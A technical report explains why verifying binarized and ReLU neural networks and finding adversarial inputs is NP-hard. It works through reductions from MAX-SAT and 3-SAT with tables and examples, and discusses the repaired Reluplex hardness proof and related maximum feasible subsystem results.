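# NP-Hardness from MAX-SAT in Neural Network Verification and Adversarial Search, and What "Tractable in Practice" Means

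## Binarized networks, MAX-SAT and what NP-hard means

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and hidden activations are all +1 or −1. BNNs need little memory and run quickly on phones and embedded chips. Like other neural networks, they can misclassify an image after a very small change to its pixels. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) presents an algorithm that searches for such changes. One of its steps takes a single layer and looks for inputs that give the next layer's neurons desired values. The paper states that this problem is NP-hard "by reduction from the MAX-SAT problem", so nobody knows a fast general method for it. The paper also reports that a solver found the best answer in a few seconds for networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons.

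Both statements can be true. NP-hardness is a claim about all possible layers of all sizes, while the times of a few seconds were measured on some trained networks of moderate size. The relationship between the two results depends on which networks the hardness proofs require and how solvers perform as networks grow.

### A binarized layer by hand

Each neuron in a BNN layer multiplies every input by its weight, +1 or −1, and adds up the results. It outputs +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 if the sum is negative. This is the sign function with the convention sign(0) = +1, which is needed because an even number of ±1 inputs can add up to zero. The output layer doesn't apply the sign function. Its sums are the class scores, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

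For example, a layer might have two binary inputs, h₁ and h₂, and three neurons with weights (+1, +1), (+1, −1) and (−1, −1). The inputs have only four possible combinations, so a small table can show the layer's whole behaviour.

| h₁, h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | −h₁ − h₂ | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | +1, +1, −1 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +1, +1, +1 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +1, −1, +1 |
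| −1, −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1, +1, +1 |

Three outputs of ±1 could form eight patterns, but this layer produces only four. With 100 inputs, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰.

Real BNNs usually apply batch normalization between the sum and the sign. It rescales each neuron's sum s to z = α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ, where b is the neuron's bias, μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation recorded in training, and α and γ are learned numbers. These are all constants after training, and *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to fold them into one threshold. If α is positive, z is at least zero exactly when s is at least μ − b − σγ/α, and since s is a whole number, we can round that bound up. In the paper's example, a neuron has weights (+1, −1), b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The bound is about −1.27,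 which rounds up to −1. The possible sums are −2, 0 and 2, so the neuron outputs −1 only when the first input is −1 and the second is +1. If α is negative, the inequality reverses, and if α is zero, the output is constant.

A ReLU network, the more common kind, has real-valued weights. Each hidden neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. The network's scores therefore change continuously with the input, whereas a BNN's scores stay constant and then jump.

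### Three questions about a trained network

The *verification problem* is to decide whether a network gives the required output for every input in a given region. The region usually surrounds one input x, such as an image of a handwritten digit. Narodytska and colleagues call a network (ε, p)-robust at x if it outputs the true label of x after every change τ to x with L_p norm at most ε. The perturbation budget is ε. In the common case p = ∞, it limits the change to each pixel separately.

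*Adversarial search* looks for an input in the region that gets a wrong output. Asking whether such an input exists is the verification problem with the yes and no answers swapped. Khalil and colleagues treat the search as an optimization problem. For a given target class, they maximize the target's score minus the score of the class that the network outputs for x, over all inputs within the budget. If the difference is above zero, the network no longer outputs its original class, because at least one other class scores higher. If the maximum is below zero for every possible target, no adversarial example exists. Exact maximization therefore also solves the verification problem, but it requires one run for each alternative class.

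The *layer-target problem*, the step from the 2018 paper, concerns two neighbouring layers. The weights between them are fixed, and each neuron in the later layer has a prescribed value, +1 or −1. The task is to choose values for the earlier layer so that as many later neurons as possible take their prescribed values. For the layer in the table and the target (−1, −1, −1), at most one of the three neurons can do so. Khalil and colleagues arrived at this problem by working backwards through the network. They first write down the values of the last hidden layer that would maximize the difference in scores, then look for values one layer earlier that produce as many of these as possible, and continue down to the pixels. There the unknown is a real-valued perturbation within the budget ε, and their statement about NP-hardness covers this step too.

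### Clauses and certificates

MAX-SAT comes from logic. A *literal* is a true/false variable or its negation. A *clause* joins literals with "or", and a formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) joins clauses with "and". Here is a CNF formula with three clauses, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

(x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

*SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false satisfies this formula. Adding a fourth clause, (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four assignments then violates exactly one clause. *MAX-SAT* is the problem of finding the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy, which is three for the longer formula. If +1 stands for true and −1 for false, the three neurons in the table compute the first three clauses.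 The hardness proof for a single layer builds on this resemblance.

Complexity theory sorts yes/no questions by how the work they require grows with the length of the input. The class *P* contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on any input of length n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. *NP* contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. *co-NP* contains the questions whose "no" answers have such a certificate.

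A problem can be in NP without being hard, because every problem in P is also in NP. For example, primality testing had been known to be in NP since the mid-1970s, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur proved that it is in P (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

An adversarial example is its own certificate, because checking it takes only a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original image and one run of the network. For an image of 784 pixels and five hidden layers of 500 neurons, the run takes about 1.4 million additions and subtractions, a fraction of a second on any computer. No single image can certify that there are no adversarial examples. If pixel values are whole numbers and ε is 1, each pixel can stay the same or move one step up or down, which gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images to rule out, roughly 10³⁷⁴. Some networks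 have short proofs of robustness, for example when crude bounds on each neuron's sum already keep the right class on top, but nobody knows a form of proof that stays short for every robust network. Because an adversarial example can be checked quickly, the yes/no form of adversarial search is in NP and the verification problem is in co-NP. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves the corresponding pair of results for ReLU networks.

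Maximization requires both a solution and a proof that no better one exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from route planning. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could add up its length. Researchers didn't finish proving that no shorter trip exists until May 2004, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

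Because of this asymmetry, verification programs have two separate standards to meet. A verifier is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and *complete* if it settles every instance given enough time. Fast attacks that follow the gradient of the score are incomplete searches. Finding an image that fools the network proves it unsafe, but failing to find one doesn't prove it safe.

### Which way a reduction runs

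A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another, such that the answer to the translated problem gives the answer to the original. For example, adding up a grocery bill reduces to preparing a tax return, because you can enter every item as income and read off the total. Preparing tax returns is therefore at least as hard as adding up grocery bills. The reduction doesn't show that adding up grocery bills is hard, but if it were known to be hard, preparing tax returns would be hard too.

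A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete. The answer to a MAX-SAT problem is a number rather than yes or no, so MAX-SAT falls outside NP. It is still NP-hard because SAT reduces to it, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together equals its total number of clauses. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce a known NP-hard problem to it. Khalil and colleagues appeal to such a reduction, which turns any MAX-SAT formula into a layer with a target. A fast method for all layer-target problems would therefore give a fast method for MAX-SAT.

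The opposite translation, from networks into formulas, is also common. Narodytska and colleagues write a BNN and the question of whether it has an adversarial example as a CNF formula, which they give to a SAT solver. This report calls such a translation an *encoding*, to distinguish it from a hardness reduction. An encoding lets us apply decades of work on solvers to networks. It also shows that the network problem is no harder than SAT, apart from the overhead of the translation. It cannot show that the network problem is hard, because easy problems have encodings too. For example, a fast algorithm exists for SAT formulas with at most two literals per clause, and each of these formulas is already a valid input for a general SAT solver.

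A hardness result for BNN verification reduces SAT, or MAX-SAT, to a question about BNNs. The everyday statement "BNN verification reduces to SAT" describes a reduction in the opposite direction, but it is easy to mistake for a hardness result. Bollig gives reductions in both directions for ReLU networks. He translates networks into formulas of linear arithmetic, which shows that deciding whether an input with given properties exists is in NP. He also translates SAT formulas with three literals per clause into networks, which shows that the problem is NP-hard. Both translations are needed to show that it is NP-complete.

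### What NP-hardness leaves open

The layer-target problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the instance. The condition is needed because nobody has proved that P and NP differ, although most complexity theorists expect that they do.

NP-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that is fast on most instances, or on all the instances that training produces. It also allows for a fast answer to any single instance, however large. Proving Helsgaun's traveling salesman tour optimal solved one instance of an NP-hard problem but did not make the general problem any easier.

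NP-hardness also does not give a running time for a fixed size. Two layers of 500 neurons have 250,000 weights of ±1 between them, so there are 2^250,000 possible weight matrices, each with 2^500 possible targets. Because these numbers are finite, a table could in principle hold the best answer to every one of these problems, and a program could look it up. Nobody could build the table, but because it exists mathematically, the term "NP-hard" cannot apply to layers of exactly 500 neurons, only to a problem in which the layers can grow without limit.

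At moderate sizes, an exponential algorithm can also be faster than a polynomial one. At n = 500, an algorithm that needs 1.01ⁿ steps finishes in about 145 steps, while one that needs n¹⁰ steps takes about 10²⁷, or about 30 billion years on a computer doing a billion steps per second.

To rule out algorithms slower than polynomial time, theorists have had to assume more than P ≠ NP. They usually assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that SAT with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that the hypothesis is false, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later. OpenAI's algorithm is subexponential rather than polynomial, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* noted at the time of the announcement,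 before outside experts had checked the proof. P versus NP therefore remains open, and the layer-target problem is NP-hard whether or not these proofs are correct.

In Khalil and colleagues' experiments, complexity classification did not predict running time. They regarded both the layer-target problem and the attack on the whole network as NP-hard, and the whole-network attack as no harder in theory. Their solver finished the layer problems in seconds, but on the whole-network problem it could reach a proven optimum only for small networks and small budgets.

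## From MAX-SAT to a single layer: the reduction worked out

The layer-target problem fits into one formula. Take two neighbouring hidden layers with r neurons each. Let wⱼ stand for the weights that lead into neuron j of the later layer, and Tⱼ for that neuron's prescribed value. In slightly different notation, the problem that Khalil and colleagues pose is

maximize Σⱼ 1[sign(wⱼ · h) = Tⱼ] over all h in {−1, +1}ʳ.

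Here h lists the values of the earlier layer, and wⱼ · h is the weighted sum that neuron j computes. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the total is the number of neurons on target. At the bottom of the network, the unknown is a perturbation p of an image x, whose n pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

maximize Σⱼ 1[sign(wⱼ · (x + p)) = Tⱼ] over all p in [−ε, ε]ⁿ with 0 ≤ x + p ≤ 1.

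The preprint gives no construction for its claim that both problems are NP-hard. The constructions below are not Khalil and colleagues' own, but a reader can check each one by adding small numbers. They all use a target of +1 for every neuron. The attack can produce this target, because +1 is the best value for each neuron in the last hidden layer when every weight into the class the attacker wants is +1 and every weight into the currently predicted class is −1.

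### One neuron per clause

Suppose that a formula has n variables and m clauses, and that no clause mentions a variable twice. (We can delete a repeated literal. A clause that contains both x and ¬x is always true, so we can remove it and add one to the final count.)

The easiest construction allows weights of 0 as well as ±1 and gives each neuron a whole-number bias. The earlier layer has one neuron per variable, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The later layer has one neuron per clause. Its weight is +1 for each variable that appears unnegated in the clause, −1 for each variable that appears negated, and 0 for the rest. For a clause with k literals, the bias is k − 1. For example, the clause ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄ gives the sum −h₁ + h₂ + h₄ + 2.

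Each true literal adds +1 to the sum and each false one adds −1, so if t of the k literals are true, together they contribute t − (k − t) = 2t − k. The bias brings the total to 2t − 1. This is −1 when no literal is true and at least +1 otherwise, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when the clause is true.

For every assignment, the number of neurons on target therefore equals the number of satisfied clauses. The layer has mn weights and m biases, which is polynomial in the size of the formula, so the translation is a valid reduction.

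The unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the previous section is the smallest example of the correspondence. Its clauses contain every combination of signs, and the four neurons have the following sums.

| h₁, h₂ | x₁ ∨ x₂: h₁ + h₂ + 1 | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂: h₁ − h₂ + 1 | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂: −h₁ + h₂ + 1 | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂: −h₁ − h₂ + 1 | Neurons on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
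| −1, +1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In every row, the neuron of the one violated clause misses its target.

Clauses with two literals would work without the bias, because one true and one false literal sum to zero and sign(0) = +1. With three literals, one true and two false literals sum to −1, so the neuron needs the bias to output +1.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) uses the same neuron for clauses of three literals, with the bias supplied as an extra input fixed at 2. Its proof concerns a whole network, in which a further neuron combines the outputs of the clause neurons into one answer.

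### Removing the zeros and the biases

The first formula in this section has no zero weights and no biases, so a hardness proof for this exact problem must make the unwanted inputs cancel and build the bias from inputs.

The reduction uses two copies of each variable to achieve the cancellation. If both copies hold the same value, the weights (+1, +1) contribute twice that value to the sum, (−1, −1) contribute minus twice that value, and (+1, −1) contribute nothing, so they act as a zero weight.

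Two more pairs of inputs, A and B, supply the bias and should always hold +1. A clause neuron with k literals puts weights (+1, +1) on k − 1 of these pairs and (+1, −1) on the rest. Its sum is 2(2t − k) + 2(k − 1) = 2(2t − 1), double the earlier sum, so it has the same sign. Two constant pairs are enough for clauses with up to three literals, and MAX-SAT remains NP-hard with that limit.

So far, nothing makes the copies agree or keeps the constants at +1. Extra neurons in the later layer, here called control neurons, enforce both conditions, and their target is also +1. Reversing the signs of all a neuron's weights reverses the sign of its sum, so two neurons with opposite weights can both output +1 only if their sums are zero.

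Let dᵢ be the difference between the two copies in pair i, for i = 1, …, n + 2. It is 0 if they agree and +2 or −2 if they don't. A neuron with weights (+1, −1) on every pair computes d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ₊₂, and together with its reversal it forces this sum to be zero. But +2 in one pair can still cancel −2 in another, so for each pair i we add a neuron with that pair's two weights swapped, along with its reversal. The new sum is the old one minus 2dᵢ, and it also has to be zero. Subtracting the two equations gives dᵢ = 0, so the copies in every pair agree.

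Each constant pair needs one more control neuron, with (+1, +1) on that pair and (+1, −1) on all the others. When the copies in every pair agree, this neuron's sum is +2 if the constant is +1 and −2 if it is −1.

This gives 2(n + 3) neurons for agreement and two for the constants, 2n + 8 control neurons in total. One copy of each isn't enough, because the layer-target problem only counts how many neurons are on target, so an optimal input could miss one control neuron to gain two clause neurons. The layer therefore contains m + 1 copies of every control neuron. An input that satisfies all the controls has at least (m + 1)(2n + 8) neurons on target. An input that violates one control loses all m + 1 copies of it, so even if it gains all m clause neurons, it reaches at most (m + 1)(2n + 8) − 1. Every optimal input therefore satisfies all the controls, and the best total is (m + 1)(2n + 8) plus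 the answer to the MAX-SAT problem.

For the four-clause formula, the layer has eight inputs. The table gives the weights of some of its neurons. A reversal has the same pattern with every sign changed.

| Neuron | x₁ copies | x₂ copies | Constant A | Constant B | Sum if copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause x₁ ∨ x₂ | + + | + + | + + | + − | 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2A |
| Clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | + + | − − | + + | + − | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2A |
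| Agreement, no pair swapped | + − | + − | + − | + − | 0 |
| Agreement, x₁ swapped | − + | + − | + − | + − | 0 |
| Constant A is +1 | + − | + − | + + | + − | 2A |
| Constant B is +1 | + − | + − | + − | + + | 2B |

The layer has 12 different control neurons, each in five copies, and four clause neurons, for a total of 64. An honest input puts 60 + 3 = 63 of them on target. Suppose instead that the copies of x₁ are +1 and −1, the copies of x₂ are −1 and +1, and both constants are +1. Neither variable then contributes anything to a clause neuron, and the constant pair A raises all four clause sums to 2. All four clause neurons are therefore on target, even though no assignment satisfies all four clauses. The differences between the copies cancel in the unswapped agreement neurons, but not in the neurons that swap x₁ or x₂. Two control neurons therefore miss their targets in all five copies,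 which reduces the total on target to 60 − 10 + 4 = 54.

The layer has 2n + 4 inputs and many more neurons, whereas Khalil and colleagues' formula has r of each. To make the layer square, we add an even number of dummy inputs. We treat them as one large pair, with +1 on half of them and −1 on the other half, and swap all of their weights together. The same subtraction forces their joint contribution to zero and requires only two more kinds of control neuron. We then choose the number of dummy inputs to equal the difference between the number of neurons and the number of original inputs. If m is odd, we also add one extra copy of some control neuron so that the two counts can match. The example becomes a layer with 74 inputs and 74 neurons.

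These layers grow much faster than the formulas they encode. Before padding, a formula with five variables and 25 clauses already requires 493 neurons, though it has only 32 possible assignments. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses requires 90,078. The strict construction can therefore encode only toy formulas in layers as wide as those Khalil and colleagues attacked. This doesn't prove that such layers are easy, because a more compact reduction might fit harder formulas into the same width. The basic construction needs only one neuron per clause, but it uses zero weights, which the trained networks don't have.

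Real BNNs fall between the two versions. Their weights are all ±1, but batch normalization gives each neuron its own threshold. The reduction therefore still needs the copies and the agreement neurons, but the thresholds replace the constant pairs.

### Pixels between black and white

Each variable becomes an input pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause is true if its literals add up to at least 1, where x counts as the pixel's value v and ¬x counts as 1 − v. The clause's neuron subtracts 1 from this sum, so for ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ it computes (1 − v₁) + v₂ − 1 = v₂ − v₁. This is again a sum with weights of ±1 and a whole-number bias.

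Pixels can also be grey, which causes a problem. If both pixels have the value ½, the literals in every clause of the example add up to exactly 1, so all four neurons output +1, even though no true/false assignment satisfies the formula.

Two control neurons per pixel remove the advantage of grey pixels. One computes v − 1, which is at least zero only at v = 1, and the other computes −v, which is at least zero only at v = 0. Both have the target +1, so at most one of them can be on target. Suppose again that the layer contains m + 1 copies of each. A pixel at 0 or 1 then puts m + 1 control neurons on target, and a grey pixel puts none. Making a pixel grey therefore takes m + 1 control neurons off target and puts at most m more clause neurons on target, so no optimum contains a grey pixel. The maximum number of neurons on target is n(m + 1) plus the MAX-SAT answer. In the example this is 10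 + 3 = 13 out of 24, while the image with two grey pixels has only four on target.

If every pixel of the original image x is grey (½) and ε = ½, each pixel can range from 0 to 1. A smaller ε doesn't make the problem easier. With ε = 0.01, each pixel can range from 0.49 to 0.51. If the control neurons have their thresholds at these two ends, and the clause thresholds shrink in proportion, all the counts stay the same. The thresholds are no longer whole numbers, but batch normalization can produce them.

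The copies from the strict construction also work here, because the subtraction that proves dᵢ = 0 holds for real numbers too. The neuron for 0 then needs exactly the opposite weights of the neuron for 1, because otherwise copies that disagree could put both neurons on target.

Goyal and Dutta instead remove grey values in the first layer of their network, which compares each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, with 127.5 and passes on +1 or −1. The layers above it therefore receive only Boolean values. The single-layer problem can't include this extra step, so control neurons have to ensure that grey pixels give no advantage.

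### Why the source is MAX-SAT

For the inner layers, reducing from SAT would have been enough. In the strict construction, some h puts every neuron on target exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so even deciding whether such an h exists is NP-hard.

MAX-SAT is the closer match to the layer-target problem because the goal in both is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. *The Approximability of Constraint Satisfaction* (Sudan, Trevisan, Williamson and a co-author, 1998) covers a general family of such problems, called Max CSP. The constraints are clauses in MAX-SAT and linear inequalities, one per neuron, in the layer-target problem. The basic construction turns each clause into one inequality and exactly preserves the number satisfied, which also matters for approximate answers.

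When clauses have at most two literals, SAT, which asks whether all the clauses can be satisfied together, is solvable in polynomial time, but MAX-SAT, which asks for the largest number that can be, is still NP-hard. The basic construction carries this difference over to neural network layers.

At the input layer, a target of +1 requires wⱼ · (x + p) ≥ 0 and a target of −1 requires wⱼ · (x + p) < 0. The limits on the pixels are also linear inequalities. Linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints on real variables, can decide in polynomial time whether some p satisfies all of them. (For the strict inequalities, we replace "< 0" with "≤ −s" and check whether s can be positive.) Deciding whether all the targets can be met at once is therefore in P, and no polynomial-time reduction from SAT to this problem exists unless P = NP.

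The hardness comes entirely from having to choose which targets to give up. In the pixel construction, the two control neurons for each pixel contradict each other, so no image can meet all the targets. We can still reduce from SAT, but the question about the layer must then include a threshold. A formula is satisfiable exactly when some image puts at least n(m + 1) + m neurons on target.

Goyal and Dutta can start from SAT because their network has another layer. Its last neuron adds the m clause outputs and subtracts m − 1. The result is +1 if all the clauses are true and negative if any is false, so the network's output shows only whether the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

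### Maximum feasible subsystems

Operations researchers knew this kind of problem long before BNNs. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, study MAX FS, the problem of finding a point that satisfies as many inequalities as possible in a linear system with no solution. Each neuron with its target is one linear inequality, so the layer-target problem is MAX FS with unknowns restricted to ±1 in the inner layers and real unknowns between fixed bounds at the input layer.

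MAX FS is NP-hard even when the unknowns are real and unbounded. It stays NP-hard when every coefficient is ±1 and every right-hand side is zero, if the all-zero solution is excluded. Such inequalities have the same form as neurons without biases. The statement by Khalil and colleagues therefore agrees with both the constructions above and older results about closely related problems.

*A Two-Phase Relaxation-Based Heuristic for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*, by Amaldi, Bruglieri and Casale, deals with bounded real unknowns. One application is planning digital television broadcasts, where the unknowns are the transmitters' powers and the aim is to cover as much territory or as many people as possible. They compare the role of MAX FS for linear inequalities to that of MAX-SAT for clauses, but note that the comparison fails in one respect, because checking whether a whole system of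 linear inequalities has a solution takes only polynomial time. The same difference in difficulty between meeting all targets and meeting as many as possible appears at the input layer.

Another of their applications is the linear classifier, which separates two groups of data points with a flat boundary. If no boundary separates them perfectly, the task is to classify as many points correctly as possible. A single artificial neuron does the same job. The layer-target problem, finding inputs that put most of a layer on target, is mathematically the same as training one neuron to fit most of a data set. The weights of each neuron in the later layer act as a data point, the neuron's target acts as the label, and the unknown values of the earlier layer act as the classifier's weights.

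In many applications, some inequalities must hold and others are only desirable. In Hommersom's (2014) *A maximum feasible linear subsystem problem for modeling noise pollution around airports*, for example, a flight schedule must respect the noise limits at government measuring points and should keep as many houses as possible below a second limit. The layer-target problem has no compulsory inequalities, since every neuron counts equally, but repeating a control neuron m + 1 times has the same effect as making its inequality compulsory.

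Hommersom also describes an easy case. If every coefficient and noise limit is zero or positive, and there is no minimum number of flights, an empty schedule satisfies all the inequalities. A layer is similarly easy if all its weights and targets are +1, because setting every input to +1 meets every target. Clauses become hard to satisfy together when some contain a variable and others contain its negation, which gives the corresponding neurons opposite weights on the same input.

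Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter note that MAX FS with unknowns restricted to 0 or 1 contains a well-known graph problem, maximum stable set. A stable set is a group of nodes in which no two are joined by an edge. The same idea gives a hardness proof without clauses for layers that allow biases and zero weights. Each node gets one input and one neuron with target +1. The neuron has weight +1 on its own node, −1 on each of its d neighbours, and bias −d. It outputs +1 only if its own input is +1 and all its neighbours' inputs are −1, in which case its sum is 1 + d − d = 1. Any wrong input lowers the sum to −1 or less. The nodes whose neurons are on target therefore form a stable set, and the largest possible number of neurons on target is the size of the largest stable set. For three nodes in a row, the inputs +1, −1, +1 put the two outer neurons on target, and no input puts all three on target.

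## Hardness proofs for whole networks

In the single-layer constructions, each clause has its own neuron with its own target. An attack on a whole network has only one goal, a wrong class, so a hardness proof must also combine the clauses into a single result. The best-known proof of this kind, for ReLU networks, is in an appendix to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The paper presents a verification program of the same name and tests it on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions.

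The reachability problem is to decide, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some input satisfies the input constraints and produces an output that satisfies the output constraints. Adversarial search is a special case if the budget ε limits each pixel separately. The input constraints then keep every pixel within ε of its original value, and the output constraint requires a particular wrong class to score at least as high as the right one, so each wrong class must be checked separately.

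### A formula built from ReLUs

Katz and colleagues reduce from 3-SAT, which is SAT with three literals in every clause. They write true as 1 and false as 0 and build the formula from small groups of neurons called gadgets. The NOT gadget computes 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the OR gadget computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs exactly 1. The AND gadget adds the outputs of the m clause gadgets, and the output constraint requires the total to be m.

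Here is a formula with three clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) and (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) and (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄)

| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first row is a satisfying assignment, and the second violates one clause. The third row shows the same problem as the grey pixels in the previous section. Every literal is ½, so the literals in each clause sum to 1.5 and every OR gadget outputs 1. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones. For example, the eight clauses that combine three variables with different signs are unsatisfiable together, because each assignment violates exactly one of them, but the input with ½ everywhere still gives the required total of 8. The reduction therefore needs another gadget that excludes such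 inputs.

### Two gaps in the proof and their repair

Katz and colleagues chose a very small number t and added a gadget for each input that computes

max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t).

They required its output to lie between 0 and t, and claimed that this holds for an x between 0 and 1 exactly when x is within t of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the claim is false. At x = 2t, for instance, both ReLUs output 0, which the constraint allows. If t is at most ½, the constraint allows every x between 0 and 1.

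Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ and must output exactly 0. The two ReLUs sum to the distance between x and ½, so the output is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The table compares the two gadgets for t = 0.01.

| x | Original gadget (allowed: 0 to 0.01) | Repaired gadget (allowed: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
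| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The original gadget turns the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula into a reachability problem that has a solution. With the repaired gadget, the reachability problem has a solution exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Katz and colleagues also corrected the gadget, slightly differently, in an extended version of their paper.

The second gap is in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, which works if pixel values are whole numbers. But their networks accept real numbers, and they gave no reason why a solution should exist with few enough digits to be read, and therefore checked, in polynomial time.

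Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, which lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive. An active ReLU outputs its weighted sum, which must be at least zero, while an inactive one outputs zero and its sum must be at most zero. Once the list is fixed, all the conditions are linear, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether some input satisfies them. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also proves that every solvable instance has a solution with a polynomial number of digits. The certificate that Katz and colleagues proposed is therefore valid, but the proof needed this extra step.

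The difficulty lies in finding a list of active ReLUs that works as a certificate. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, so a list is only 300 bits long, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible lists. The Reluplex program splits a case in two only when it has to, with a ReLU active in one and inactive in the other. In the aircraft tests, the maximum depth of nested splits was always well below 300.

### How small a hard network can be

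The networks in the repaired proof already have few layers, and Sälzer and Lange reduced them further. One hidden layer and one output are enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network computes

y = Σᵢ [max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ).

Here sⱼ is the sum of the values of the literals in clause j, and every xᵢ must lie between 0 and 1. Each variable contributes its distance from ½, which is at most ½ and equals ½ only at 0 and 1. Each clause subtracts a positive amount unless sⱼ is at least 1. The output y is therefore at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So y can equal n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The hidden layer has 2n + m ReLUs, which makes 11 for the three-clause example. The network outputs 2 for the first row of the earlier table, 1 for the second and 0 for the third.

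The problem stays NP-hard even if the network contains only ReLUs and each neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights.

Sälzer and Lange's constructions need weights and biases of −1, 0, ½ and 1, a combination that real networks may not contain. Sälzer and Lange therefore also proved, using a network with eight layers, that the problem remains NP-hard when the only weights and biases allowed are zero, any one negative number and any one positive number. If the input constraints may link several inputs, two values, c and −c, are enough. With c = 1, this covers ReLU networks in which every weight and bias is +1 or −1.

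The proof for two weight values replaces zero weights with pairs that cancel, like the copies in the single-layer construction. In a hidden layer, two neurons with identical incoming weights always have the same output, so outgoing weights c and −c cancel. The inputs have no earlier layer to relate their values, so Sälzer and Lange add the constraint that one input in each pair is the negative of the other. A perturbation budget can't impose this constraint because it limits each pixel separately. The result for two weight values therefore doesn't apply directly to robustness around an image.

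### The binarized version

The proof by Goyal and Dutta is simpler because BNN neurons output only +1 or −1. Their basic problem, BNN-SAT, is to decide whether some input of +1s and −1s makes a single-output BNN produce +1. A weight of −1 serves as NOT. The OR neuron adds 2 to the sum of three literals, as in the single-layer reduction.

If t of the m clause outputs are +1 and the other m − t are −1, the AND neuron, which subtracts m − 1 from their total, has the sum

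t − (m − t) − (m − 1) = 2(t − m) + 1.

This is 1 if t = m, and each false clause lowers it by 2, so the neuron outputs +1 only if all m of its inputs are +1. Goyal and Dutta's preprint has a misprint here, giving −1 as the output when all the inputs are +1, but the formula for the neuron is correct and the proof works with it.

For the three-clause formula above, with −1 in place of 0, the first two rows of the table become:

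| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Sums of the OR neurons | Their outputs | Sum of the AND neuron | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | +1, +1, +1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 3, −1, 3 | +1, −1, +1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |

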